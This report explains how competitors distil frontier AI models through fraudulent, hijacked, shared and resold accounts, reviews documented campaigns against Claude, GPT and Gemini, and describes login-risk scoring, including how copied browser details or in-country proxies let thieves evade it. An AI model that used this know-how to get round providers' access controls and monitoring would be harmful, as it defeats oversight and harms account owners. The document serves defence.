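# Technical defences against distillation of frontier AI models through fraudulent and compromised accounts

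## What distillation is and why it runs through accounts

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models, training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate the answers of a large one that is expensive to run. A competitor can do the same with a model it doesn't own if it can send that model questions and keep the replies. Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) have all reported campaigns to distil their models this way, and Anthropic and OpenAI have named Chinese AI companies as responsible.

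Adversarial distillation is the usual name for distillation done covertly, at scale and without permission from the provider, the company that runs the teacher and sells access to it. Some sources call it "illicit" or "malicious" distillation. The distiller needs the teacher's replies, often millions of them, but does not need to steal its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Distillation therefore bypasses the protections for weights in which US companies have invested heavily, as the think tank CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out. A provider sends replies only to an account or to a key that belongs to one, so a company that the provider would refuse as a customer needs many accounts in other names.

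### How a student learns from a teacher

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original technique in 2015. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The 2015 method trains a student model to match all of the teacher model's probabilities, such as 60% for one token, 30% for another and small shares for the rest. A paying customer normally gets only the token the teacher outputs, so Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the classic form is impossible through commercial access. He considers what people now call distillation closer to synthetic data, because developers collect a stronger model's outputs and train their own model to predict them.

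Developers call that training step supervised fine-tuning. They start from a model that has already learned general language from an enormous body of text, and show it pairs of questions and answers. For a question x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training pushes down the quantity

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to each token the teacher actually wrote. L is small when the student would have been likely to write the same answer itself. Over enough pairs the student picks up the teacher's way of answering, including on questions outside the set. How far it gets depends partly on how many outputs the distiller can collect and how much computing power it has, according to the industry body Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*. It also depends on skill. Lambert mentions many cases where the outputs of a particular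 teacher unexpectedly made the student worse.

The teacher can also grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, the student tries a problem repeatedly, something scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A simple program can score a sum, but only a very capable model can judge whether an entire codebase has been converted to another programming language with every feature preserved, according to CNAS. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek sent Claude grading tasks with scoring rubrics, so that Claude in effect supplied the reward signal. The distiller still has to pay for generating the attempts, which must come from the student and account for most of the computing cost of reinforcement learning, as Interconnects notes.

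Distillers also use teacher models for routine work, such as writing practice problems and removing errors from training data. This makes detection harder, because many ordinary customers ask models to grade, tidy or rewrite text. The Frontier Model Forum says people also use every method on its list for benign reasons.

### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers usually hide, summarise or encrypt this text, which is called the reasoning trace. It is better training material for a distiller than the final answer because it shows the steps that led to the answer, and each token of those steps gives the student model something more to learn to predict.

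To test how much the difference matters, OpenAI trained copies of the same base model on either exact reasoning traces or reasoning summaries and final answers, as part of the work behind *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). The copies trained on exact traces scored higher across cybersecurity benchmarks, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) says the training consisted of supervised fine-tuning and a light round of reinforcement learning. OpenAI has an interest in this result, since it hides its traces and many users would rather it didn't, and the experiment covers only coding and security work. Still, distillers' behaviour also suggests that the traces are valuable. Of the five labs for which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives totals, four targeted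 Claude's reasoning traces.

Anthropic reports from its own research that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over from one subject to another. The teacher's safeguards don't transfer to the student. If this is right, a provider can't solve the problem by blocking only dangerous topics.

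### What providers allow and what they forbid

Much distillation is allowed. The Frontier Model Forum counts a company's distillation of its own models as authorised, along with training on an open model whose licence permits it. OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers who want custom versions of its models. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers' models, has a setting that limits a request to models whose developers permit distillation, though CNAS notes that users have to switch it on.

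Providers' terms of service have long prohibited using outputs to build competing models, though enforcement has been patchy. According to Interconnects, academics and open-model builders in the United States worried about the clause in 2022 and 2023, but their concern faded in 2024 and no action followed against the smaller developers.

Regional bans are a separate rule. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. This affects many people with no interest in distillation. A programmer in Shanghai who buys Claude through a reseller to fix some code is breaking the regional rule without distilling anything. A graduate student in Ohio who trains a small model on a few thousand answers may be breaking the competition clause, but is doing so openly and on a small scale. A detector built to enforce either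 rule alone would flag many people who aren't running adversarial distillation campaigns.

The published definitions differ slightly in what they cover. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* requires only that the use be systematic and unauthorised. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) includes secrecy and industrial scale in its definition. CNAS restricts the term to work done for a foreign adversary or for companies under that adversary's jurisdiction, which would exclude an American start-up using the same methods. The distiller's nationality hardly matters for technical defences, except where it triggers a regional ban.

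### The ways in, and what the provider can see

CNAS sorts the evidence into four groups. Prompt signals are the user's prompts and the model's responses. Identity signals include the API key, email address, payment card, billing address and age of the account. Network signals include the IP address, whether it belongs to a home or a business, and whether it matches the country the customer registered in. Behavioural signals emerge over time and include request volume, the same template appearing across many accounts, and a sudden switch to a new model on its release day. How much of this evidence the provider receives depends on the access route.

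A person with a consumer subscription logs in through a browser or app, which then holds a session token, a secret that the provider accepts in place of the password until it expires. The provider can observe the login, the device, the network address, the payment details and the prompts. It can also learn the customer's habits and compare an unusual login with them.

An API key is a secret string that lets a program use the model and identifies the account to bill. The program doesn't log in again for each request, and there is usually no personal device to recognise. The provider still knows which account the key belongs to, who pays, where the requests come from and what they contain. But normal business customers often have servers that send requests all night, so high volume and odd hours are weaker evidence of misuse than they would be on a personal subscription.

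Customers can also reach many models through a cloud platform. When they use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, which has all four groups of signals. Anthropic may have few or none, because Amazon promises its customers that it will not share their inputs and outputs with model providers. If a distiller splits a campaign between a developer's own API and two clouds, each company sees only part of it.

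Third-party routers such as OpenRouter also make it harder for providers to identify who is using their models. They offer a single connection to many models and can send requests under their own credentials and network address, so the provider receives the prompt without learning which customer sent it. The company running the router knows who the customer is but has no obligation to tell the provider. Distillers can also run routing software such as LiteLLM on their own machines, in which case no outside company has that information.

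Proxy resellers sell access to models through accounts they control. Those serving the Chinese market are called "transfer stations". Resellers can replace the customer's identity, disguise the network origin and hide a distillation campaign's requests among unrelated ones. CNAS points out that they can't hide the prompt, because the model has to process it to answer.

Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the exchanges. It relayed almost 300,000 requests this way over ten days. The prompts came from ordinary users doing ordinary work, so a search for artificial-looking questions would have found little odd about the requests themselves.

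### The documented campaigns

Providers measure campaigns in exchanges, each made up of one request and the model's response. Most of the public figures come from three Anthropic documents: the February 2026 disclosure, a June letter to the leaders of the US Senate banking committee, and the September threat report. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) carried Reuters' account of the letter, and ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) gives the letter's figures. In February, Google described a campaign against Gemini's reasoning. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a July campaign.

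| Source | Lab accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | – | over 150,000 | part of about 24,000 for the three labs |
| same | Moonshot | – | over 3.4 million | hundreds |
| same | MiniMax | – | over 13 million | part of the same 24,000 |
| Anthropic's June 2026 letter, in ChinaTechNews | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | about 28.8 million | about 25,000 |
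| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| same | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| same | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | – |
| same | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| same | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |
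| Google, February 2026 | – | – | over 100,000 prompts | – |
| OpenAI, September 2026, in Johnson | Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | 1 to 28 July 2026 | 16,000 prompts on 24 and 25 July | 4,000 users on those two days; 15,000 by 28 July |

The two Alibaba rows overlap from the start of May to 5 June and use different counts, so adding them would be a mistake. The account figures are also hard to compare, because the September figure covers one pool and the June figure covers a whole campaign. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several labs were customers of the same proxy networks.

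The amount of training data in an exchange also varies. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its requests to have Claude clean up outputs it had already harvested. Interconnects describes DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure as barely enough for a substantive experiment. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, had about 20 billion. If his assumption is roughly right, the larger campaigns collected enough text to matter for training.

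All of these numbers come from the companies under attack and cover only the campaigns those companies detected and chose to disclose. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese companies but describes the overall scale only as billions of tokens across millions of exchanges.

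### Five kinds of access

Each of the five kinds of access below calls for a different defence, but press reports tend to describe them all as fake or stolen accounts. Providers also blur the differences. Anthropic, for example, writes of fake accounts created with stolen credit cards, login credentials and API keys, which combines at least three different problems. Most of the accounts in the public record appear to be new ones opened for distillation, though no published figure shows how many belonged to real customers.

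- A fraudulent account is one that somebody opened under a false identity or with stolen or disposable payment details. Alibaba's first pool was of this kind, and relied on throwaway email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so that it looks like ordinary users. The provider can try to stop such an account at sign-up, or later by linking it to others in the same network. It has no genuine customer to lose by closing the account.
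- A compromised account belongs to a real customer, and someone else is using it without that customer's consent. Sign-up checks are no help, because a real person passed them. The provider has to notice that the person logging in has changed, and then return the account to its owner, who has done nothing wrong.
- A stolen API key lets a program run up requests on the victim's bill without logging in at all, so login checks don't apply. Here the work is in keeping keys from leaking, limiting what each key can do and revoking the ones that get out.
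- With a willingly shared subscription, the account is real, someone has paid for it, and the owner has agreed to the sharing. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese AI companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers. An owner who is in on the arrangement can pass an identity check or approve a login on request. That leaves usage as the main giveaway, and the agencies advise providers to monitor the ratio of subscriptions to usage.
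- Purchased transcripts require no access by the distiller. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on Claude conversations that it had bought from data vendors, according to Anthropic. The users had reached Claude through third-party applications and routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them. Banning every account SenseTime held would not have stopped those sales. A provider can pursue the intermediaries that do the recording, or it can make the text less useful for training in the first place, for example by returning a summary in place of the full reasoning trace.

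## How distillers obtain accounts, credentials and resold access

A lab that wants a few million replies from Claude can rent access from resellers instead of opening thousands of accounts itself. Most of the resellers' customers just want a cheap coding assistant. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described the Chinese side of this market for the newsletter ChinaTalk and found that almost nobody runs the whole supply chain. Some people create or acquire accounts, and others sell the phone numbers and payment cards that sign-up requires. A reseller pools the accounts behind a single web address and sells access to programmers, companies and smaller resellers. If a provider shuts down one reseller, that reseller's suppliers and customers are still there, and Qian says a replacement can appear within hours.

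### Where accounts and keys come from

Many of the accounts in these pools are new ones that account merchants register in bulk, partly to collect the free credit that comes with them. Anthropic gives $5 to new API accounts, according to Qian, and cloud platforms give more. *Free tokens for sale*, by the login-software company Okta, describes a reseller called Poison Claude, which told its customers that it pooled accounts holding $100 of Amazon promotional credit and charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. Okta found a status page, left exposed by the operators, that showed 881 users. In February Anthropic reported that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its arrangements for educational users, security researchers and start-ups.

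Other accounts are stolen. Infostealers are malicious programs that copy saved passwords, session tokens and keys from a victim's computer, and some are hidden in doctored copies of games. Vendors sell the stolen data in bundles called logs and give some away as advertising. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined a free batch released on Telegram on 2 August 2026, which covered 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. It found 561 Anthropic session tokens on 404 of the machines, and 164 of the tokens had not expired. The batch also contained 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI.

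A session token is more useful to a thief than a password because it lets the thief skip both the password prompt and any second check, such as a code sent to a phone. An unexpired token can still fail if the victim's employer has spotted the theft and reset the account, or accepts connections only from its own network.

Alibaba's spring 2026 campaign used about 25,000 accounts. Going by Okta's count, replacing them with hijacked ones would take the live Anthropic tokens from about 150 batches of this size, assuming that every token worked and no two batches overlapped. This isn't impossible, since infostealers collect new data every day and vendors keep most of it for paying customers, but it looks like much more trouble than registering accounts in bulk.

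Thieves also get passwords by phishing, which tricks the owner into typing them into a fake page, and by trying passwords leaked from other websites, since many people reuse them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes corporate developer accounts as especially valuable targets. Whoever controls one can create new API keys, remove spending limits and switch off the alerts that would warn the victim.

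API keys leak easily because programmers copy them into code and configuration files. Unit 42's list of sources includes badly secured file shares, code repositories and poisoned software packages, which steal secrets from a developer's machine and then spread through whatever that developer publishes. One criminal in Anthropic's September report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secrets left in the code. Microsoft (2026) described break-ins at companies' AI servers, where attackers could reach the companies' keys for model providers. Okta's batch contained only 24 working API keys, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. That count understates what stolen keys are worth, because a single company key with no spending cap can carry far more traffic than a personal subscription.

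Some resellers steal credentials from their own customers. ThreatCluster's *Malicious LLM Proxy Routers Compromise AI Security* summarises a test of 28 paid and 400 free routing services, in which 17 accessed decoy Amazon credentials planted by the researchers. A programmer who sends a company's code through such a service may expose keys that someone then adds to a pool.

People who steal credentials often sell them. Brokers offer developer accounts on dark-web markets, while vendors on messaging platforms sell weekly or monthly subscriptions to fresh logs. Buyers can get software that extracts tokens for AI services from these logs. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) also describes vendors advertising stolen tokens alongside "checkers", which test whether a token still works.

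### Stolen model access since 2024

In May 2024, researchers at the security company Sysdig coined "LLMjacking" for the use of stolen cloud credentials to run language models at the victim's expense. The thieves they observed targeted Claude models and used a proxy that could give other people access to the hijacked accounts. Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day.

Microsoft sued a similar group, which it calls Storm-2139, in December 2024. The group had gathered customers' credentials from public sources, used them to get into AI services including Microsoft's own, and resold the access with tools for bypassing the safeguards. Buyers made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

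By 2026 the trade had split into specialised jobs. In the campaign described in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), one party scanned the internet for exposed AI systems, another checked that they worked, and a marketplace resold access to models from more than 30 providers. Cohen and Fogel's company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions against its decoy AI servers between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day (Techzine, *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*).

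Victims' bills have also grown. Okta mentions a software architect who owed $25,000, an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen API key, and a third victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Unit 42 has handled cases in which thieves used stolen credentials in a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. Both figures of nearly $1 million may refer to the same incident.

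None of these cases involves a lab that trained a model on the output. Storm-2139's customers wanted images. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes three operators who hijacked decoy AI servers between March and May 2026. Two did so to run automated hacking tools, and the third wanted help reverse-engineering websites. In Anthropic's September report, a criminal used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

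Unit 42 comes closest to linking stolen keys to distillation. In some of its cases, it traced huge numbers of malicious requests to domains running the software that transfer stations use, which is good evidence that stolen keys end up in resellers' pools. It also says competing states can use such services to train their own models, but it names no state or lab that did so. Anthropic has tied several labs to proxy resellers and says the resellers often use API credentials stolen from real companies and individuals. Each half of the chain therefore has some support, but nobody has published a case that follows a particular stolen key from its owner, through a reseller, to a lab's training data.

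### How a proxy reseller works

A customer of a transfer station pays in yuan through Alipay or WeChat and points a coding tool at the reseller's server instead of Anthropic's. For each request, the reseller's routing software checks that the customer has credit, picks an account from its pool, forwards the request under that account and passes the reply back. To Anthropic, the request appears to come from an ordinary customer at the location of the reseller's server. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on making such routers safer, points out that the complete request and response are readable inside the router; the reseller can therefore save both.

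The software is mostly open source, and much of it has legitimate uses. The programmer Willison (2026) describes one-api and its offshoot new-api, which many resellers run, as legitimate products for spreading requests across a set of credentials. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", their term for services that sell indirect access to commercial models in restricted regions, using the seller's credentials and without documenting where the requests go. Eleven of the 17 ran on one-api, new-api or similar systems.

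Hobbyists have also built tools for using free accounts. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots and coding tools into an API. They traced 1,588 routes from a project to a model, 304 of which could choose or rotate among several accounts to use up each one's free allowance. Ninety-three per cent of the projects date from 2026. The study leaves out routes that rely only on paid subscriptions or developer APIs, so it is little help in estimating the size of the market distillers use, but it shows that software for rotating accounts is now easy to find. Chinese companies are affected too, since the web versions of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen are among the most common sources of free access.

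The resellers that Anthropic linked to distillation work on a larger scale. Anthropic calls their networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one that Anthropic bans. A cluster spreads its traffic over Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, so no single ban or company can stop it. In February Anthropic reported that one proxy network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

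Spreading requests over so many accounts keeps the traffic on each one low, though the volume varies a lot. Moonshot's ten-day relay of its customers' requests averaged about six per account per day. Alibaba's spring campaign averaged about 26 per account per day, if all the accounts were active throughout. At the peak of its later campaign, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 each. That many would stand out on a personal subscription, but a business API account might exceed it in a morning. Six a day wouldn't look strange on either, so a provider would have to connect the accounts to see the campaign.

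Distillers quickly replace the accounts and routes that providers block. After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic soon moved to a second. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies use automated failover, in which software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees got round its restrictions through third-party routers that hid where requests came from, as quoted in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

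Taking down a reseller's infrastructure doesn't necessarily last either. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life-science researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down its relay networks. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. A distiller's supplier could recover in the same way, although this platform served virologists and had nothing to do with distillation.

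Resellers also mix distillation with other customers' work. Anthropic says the 20,000-account network did this to make detection harder, although a reseller that serves everyone from one pool would produce the same mixture unintentionally. Anthropic's September report also describes an account shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them was drafting a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The account was newly opened with a randomly generated email address, and its operator logged in through proxies that a banned account farm had also used. A classifier that judged a shared account by its typical request could miss a distiller among a dozen programmers, and banning the account would cut off all of them.

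### Why resold access is cheap, and who pays for it

Transfer stations commonly charge 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Qian reports a usual rate of one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens. Part of the discount comes from free credits, resold leftover quotas, and accounts with corporate or educational discounts. Some pools also contain accounts paid for with stolen cards, which cost the operator almost nothing. Qian could not establish what share these make up.

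Unit 42 gives theft a larger role, arguing that nobody can profit by buying tokens at full price and selling them at a discount, so many operators turn to stolen credentials. That argument leaves out the other sources of cheap access on Qian's list. Unit 42 also specializes in investigating thefts, so it disproportionately encounters resellers who use stolen keys.

Resellers can also save money by cheating their customers. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model endpoints at three popular shadow APIs, using a technique that identifies a model from the way it answers, and eleven failed. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google's own API and about 37 per cent through the resellers. The researchers tested OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models, so the results may not hold for resold Claude.

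This is a problem for distillers as well as honest customers. A lab that pays for a strong model's answers may receive a weaker model's answers under the same label, and then train on them. NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese labs run elaborate quality checks on the responses they collect, to find out whether a provider has tampered with them. Such checks might also catch a dishonest reseller.

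Logs can bring resellers more money than the access itself. A coding session contains the customer's instructions, the model's attempts and often some sign of whether the result worked, which makes it attractive training material. According to Qian, several Chinese developers said publicly that resellers sold access mainly to attract customers and made their profit from the logs. As of May 2026, Qian could not verify that resellers were systematically selling them. SenseTime's purchases, which Anthropic reported in September, confirm that logs are traded, but we can't tell from one buyer how many resellers take part or how much of their income comes from the trade.

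Qian argues that American officials and companies are wrong to describe this market as a tool that Chinese labs designed for distillation. The customers include students, professors, office workers and hobbyists. Zhang and colleagues found that the 17 shadow APIs were used in 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) treats the logs as a by-product of a trade that all these people finance, and expects the trade to survive anything short of an outright ban on access.

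The traffic figures fit that view fairly well. Unit 42 says that transfer stations can generate tens of millions of API calls a day, so even Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day could fit within the traffic of a few large resellers. But labs are more than incidental customers, since MiniMax set up its own reseller and Alibaba had a second pool of accounts to move to when it lost the first. A provider could make distillation more expensive without closing the wider market, or ban many hobbyists without slowing a lab much.

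### Shared and divided subscriptions

Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for usage up to a limit, while API customers pay for every token. Heavy users therefore get far more for their money from a subscription. The gap is large enough that resellers split one $200 Claude Max plan among several customers and give each an hourly quota.

The Chinese AI companies that buy subscriptions in bulk and share them among their developers exploit the same gap. This sharing breaks the rules even when the payment cards and names are genuine. *KeyPooling* (2026), a study of relays that pool API keys, notes that OpenAI bars customers from sharing, renting or reselling accounts and seats, and from selling or transferring API keys, though they may build products on the API for their own users. Hou and colleagues found that 48 of the 62 services whose terms they could examine restrict account sharing.

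People who share a subscription may use it for both ordinary programming and distillation. Anthropic found that Alibaba's staff used Claude both to generate training data and to help build training environments and other internal software. Neither the American agencies nor any provider has said how many subscriptions Chinese labs share or how many exchanges pass through them. The agencies' advice to watch for new accounts that immediately hit their maximum usage suggests that they consider shared subscriptions a significant source of traffic.

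### Relayed, replayed and purchased conversations

A distiller needs questions as well as answers, and artificial questions tend to be repetitive. Several labs avoided this problem by using their own customers' conversations.

Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed customer requests to Claude in real time and returned its replies as if their own models had written them. Most of the accounts Moonshot used for this appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs that the customer was using a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and relayed some of those requests to Claude Opus.

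Xiaomi answered customers with its own MiMo models, saved the sessions and later sent them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi launched one model with a free trial, and then extended the trial, to collect sessions from developers abroad. The evidence is that most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. A company might extend a popular trial for ordinary commercial reasons, so this claim is weaker than the claim that Xiaomi replayed the sessions.

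Relayed traffic should rise and fall with people's working hours, because each request has to reach Claude while a customer is waiting. Traffic from replayed sessions need not follow this pattern, because a lab can replay saved sessions whenever it likes and in any order.

The labs' customers did not know that their sessions were being relayed or replayed to Anthropic, which could therefore see their confidential data. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, along with working credentials for a Russian government database. It also found surveillance footage from a user probably linked to China's military, who thought he was giving it to Kimi.

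SenseTime bought its transcripts from intermediaries, but some transcripts may also circulate for free. Qian points to several public datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning with no clear origin.

MiniMax set up its own resale service through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers from this selection that MiniMax built the service to collect conversations for training, though MiniMax may simply have wanted revenue from a popular product. Either way, such a service gives a lab a supply of real users' questions, and the customers cover the cost of the answers.

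### How many accounts belonged to real customers

Anthropic says that the networks behind distillation use stolen login credentials and API keys, and that this harms legitimate customers. It does not give the number or share of either.

The accounts look newly made in the pools that Anthropic describes in detail. Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which a hijacked account would hardly need. Anthropic also calls the accounts in the Moonshot and Zhipu operations "fraudulent", but it says less about how they were obtained.

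New accounts probably also make more economic sense than hijacked ones. A reseller that needs steady service can manage a new account more easily because nobody else is using it, whereas the owner of a hijacked account may notice strange conversations, run out of quota or change the password. One seller told Okta that a "created" account was worth more than a hacked one because the provider was less likely to shut it down. He was advertising created accounts at the time and had a history of defrauding customers, so his claim is weak evidence, but the reasoning makes sense.

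Distillers may still be using hijacked accounts. Okta's batch, a single free download, contained Anthropic sessions belonging to hundreds of people. An account with a long payment history may also attract less suspicion than a new one. And a provider can mistake a hijacked account for a fraudulent one if the thief has used it heavily and the real owner never complains.

The evidence is stronger for stolen API keys than for hijacked consumer accounts. Unit 42 traced stolen keys to resellers in its investigations. The evidence for consumer accounts consists of stolen tokens on sale and a general statement from Anthropic, with no published case of a distiller using a particular person's Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini login.

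Providers hold the records that could settle this. For every account in a campaign, they could check whether it was used normally before the campaign's requests began, and whether its device, location and habits changed when they did. They could count the owners who reported a break-in, disputed a charge or recovered the account, and compare campaign accounts with the tokens and passwords in infostealer logs. For API keys, they could report how many belonged to established customers who later said the usage wasn't theirs. They would need to count willingly shared subscriptions separately, because the owners wouldn't complain.

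The results would have to cover exchanges as well as accounts. Twenty hijacked company keys in a pool of 5,000 accounts would be 0.4 per cent of the pool, but with high limits they could have carried most of the traffic.

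## Detecting a login by someone other than the account's owner

Someone using a stolen password usually logs in from a different device and internet connection than the account's owner, and at different times. Account-takeover detection looks for these differences. Each time someone logs in, the provider records details of the login, compares them with the owner's earlier logins and calculates a score for how suspicious it looks. The provider accepts logins with low scores, refuses those with high scores and asks for further proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, for those in between. Security researchers call this risk-based authentication.

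Most of the details that a login system checks to detect an intruder come from the browser and the network. *AdaptAuth* (2025), a design for such a system, lists the browser version, operating system, screen resolution, installed fonts, region of the IP address, time of day and number of recent failed attempts. It also lists mouse movements and whether the person typed or pasted the password. Large services don't disclose which details they use, so Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2020), in *Is This Really You?*, studied eight popular services from the outside to infer them.

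### How the score works

Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, carried out the first public evaluation of such a system, using logins to LinkedIn. Their score compares how likely a login would be if it came from an attacker with how likely it would be if it came from the owner:

g = [ ∏ p(A | xₖ) · p(xₖ) / p(xₖ | u, L) ] · p(u | A) / p(u | L)

Here u is the account, A is an attack, L is a legitimate login, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the details of the login, such as the address and the browser. The ∏ means that the service calculates the expression in brackets for each detail and multiplies the results.

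- p(xₖ) is the share of all logins to the service that have this detail, such as the share that use a particular browser.
- p(xₖ | u, L) is the share of the owner's own legitimate logins that have it. If the owner always uses the same browser, this number is large and the score is small.
- p(A | xₖ) is the probability that a login with this detail is an attack. Services estimate it from reputation data, such as records of addresses that have sent abuse before.
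- p(u | A) is the probability that an attack targets this account, and p(u | L) is the account's share of all legitimate logins.

Services rarely have enough recorded attacks to measure directly what attackers' logins look like. The formula instead combines reputation data with the general pattern of logins, so a new service can calculate it without any confirmed takeovers. It assumes that the details of a login are independent of each other and that attackers don't choose theirs to match the victim's. The second assumption is wrong when a thief picks a proxy in the victim's country.

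Owners sometimes log in from addresses they have never used. Without an adjustment, p(xₖ | u, L) would then be zero and the score would be undefined. Freeman and colleagues therefore reserve some probability for unseen values and give more of it to a new address at the owner's usual internet provider than to one in a new country.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Suppose an owner makes 90 per cent of their logins with one laptop browser and 90 per cent through one home internet provider. Across the whole service, that browser accounts for 2 per cent of logins and that provider for 5 per cent. Another browser accounts for 2 per cent of all logins and another provider for 1 per cent. The owner has never used either, and the service gives each a probability of 0.1 per cent for this owner. For simplicity, the example sets the last fraction to 1 and leaves out the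 reputation term, which *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) also left out in most of its tests. The service allows scores below 1, challenges scores from 1 to 100 and refuses anything higher.

| Login | Network | Device | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's laptop in a hotel in a new city | 1% ÷ 0.1% = 10 | 2% ÷ 90% = 0.022 | 0.22 | Allow |
| Unknown device, residential proxy on an unfamiliar internet provider | 1% ÷ 0.1% = 10 | 2% ÷ 0.1% = 20 | 200 | Refuse |
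| Unknown device, residential proxy on the owner's internet provider | 5% ÷ 90% = 0.056 | 2% ÷ 0.1% = 20 | 1.1 | Challenge |

The familiar laptop makes up for the unfamiliar hotel network, so the owner gets in without a challenge. The thief's result depends heavily on the proxy. If the thief also copied the owner's browser details, the score would fall to about 0.001 and the service would let the thief in without a challenge too. Reputation data can raise the thief's score. If logins from the proxy's address were 50 times more likely than average to be attacks, the 1.1 in the last row would become about 56. But many residential proxy addresses may have no record of abuse.

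### Results on real logins

Freeman and colleagues built login histories from six months of LinkedIn data in 2014 and tested the score on logins from the next six months. They used only the IP address and browser details, and set the threshold to flag 10 per cent of legitimate logins. At that threshold, the score caught 95 per cent of a botnet's attempts and 77 per cent of logins to accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as compromised. Flagging every login from a new country would have caught 99 per cent of the botnet's attempts but only about 7 per cent of the logins to compromised accounts. The attackers in those compromised accounts had already got past LinkedIn's existing defences, which included a country check, so the sample over-represents more careful attackers.

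The team also simulated thieves who had copied the owner's browser details and used an address in the right country. The score caught 74 per cent of them with reputation data and 19 per cent without it. The simulation was weighted towards addresses that LinkedIn already considered risky, so a distiller with clean residential addresses might be caught less often.

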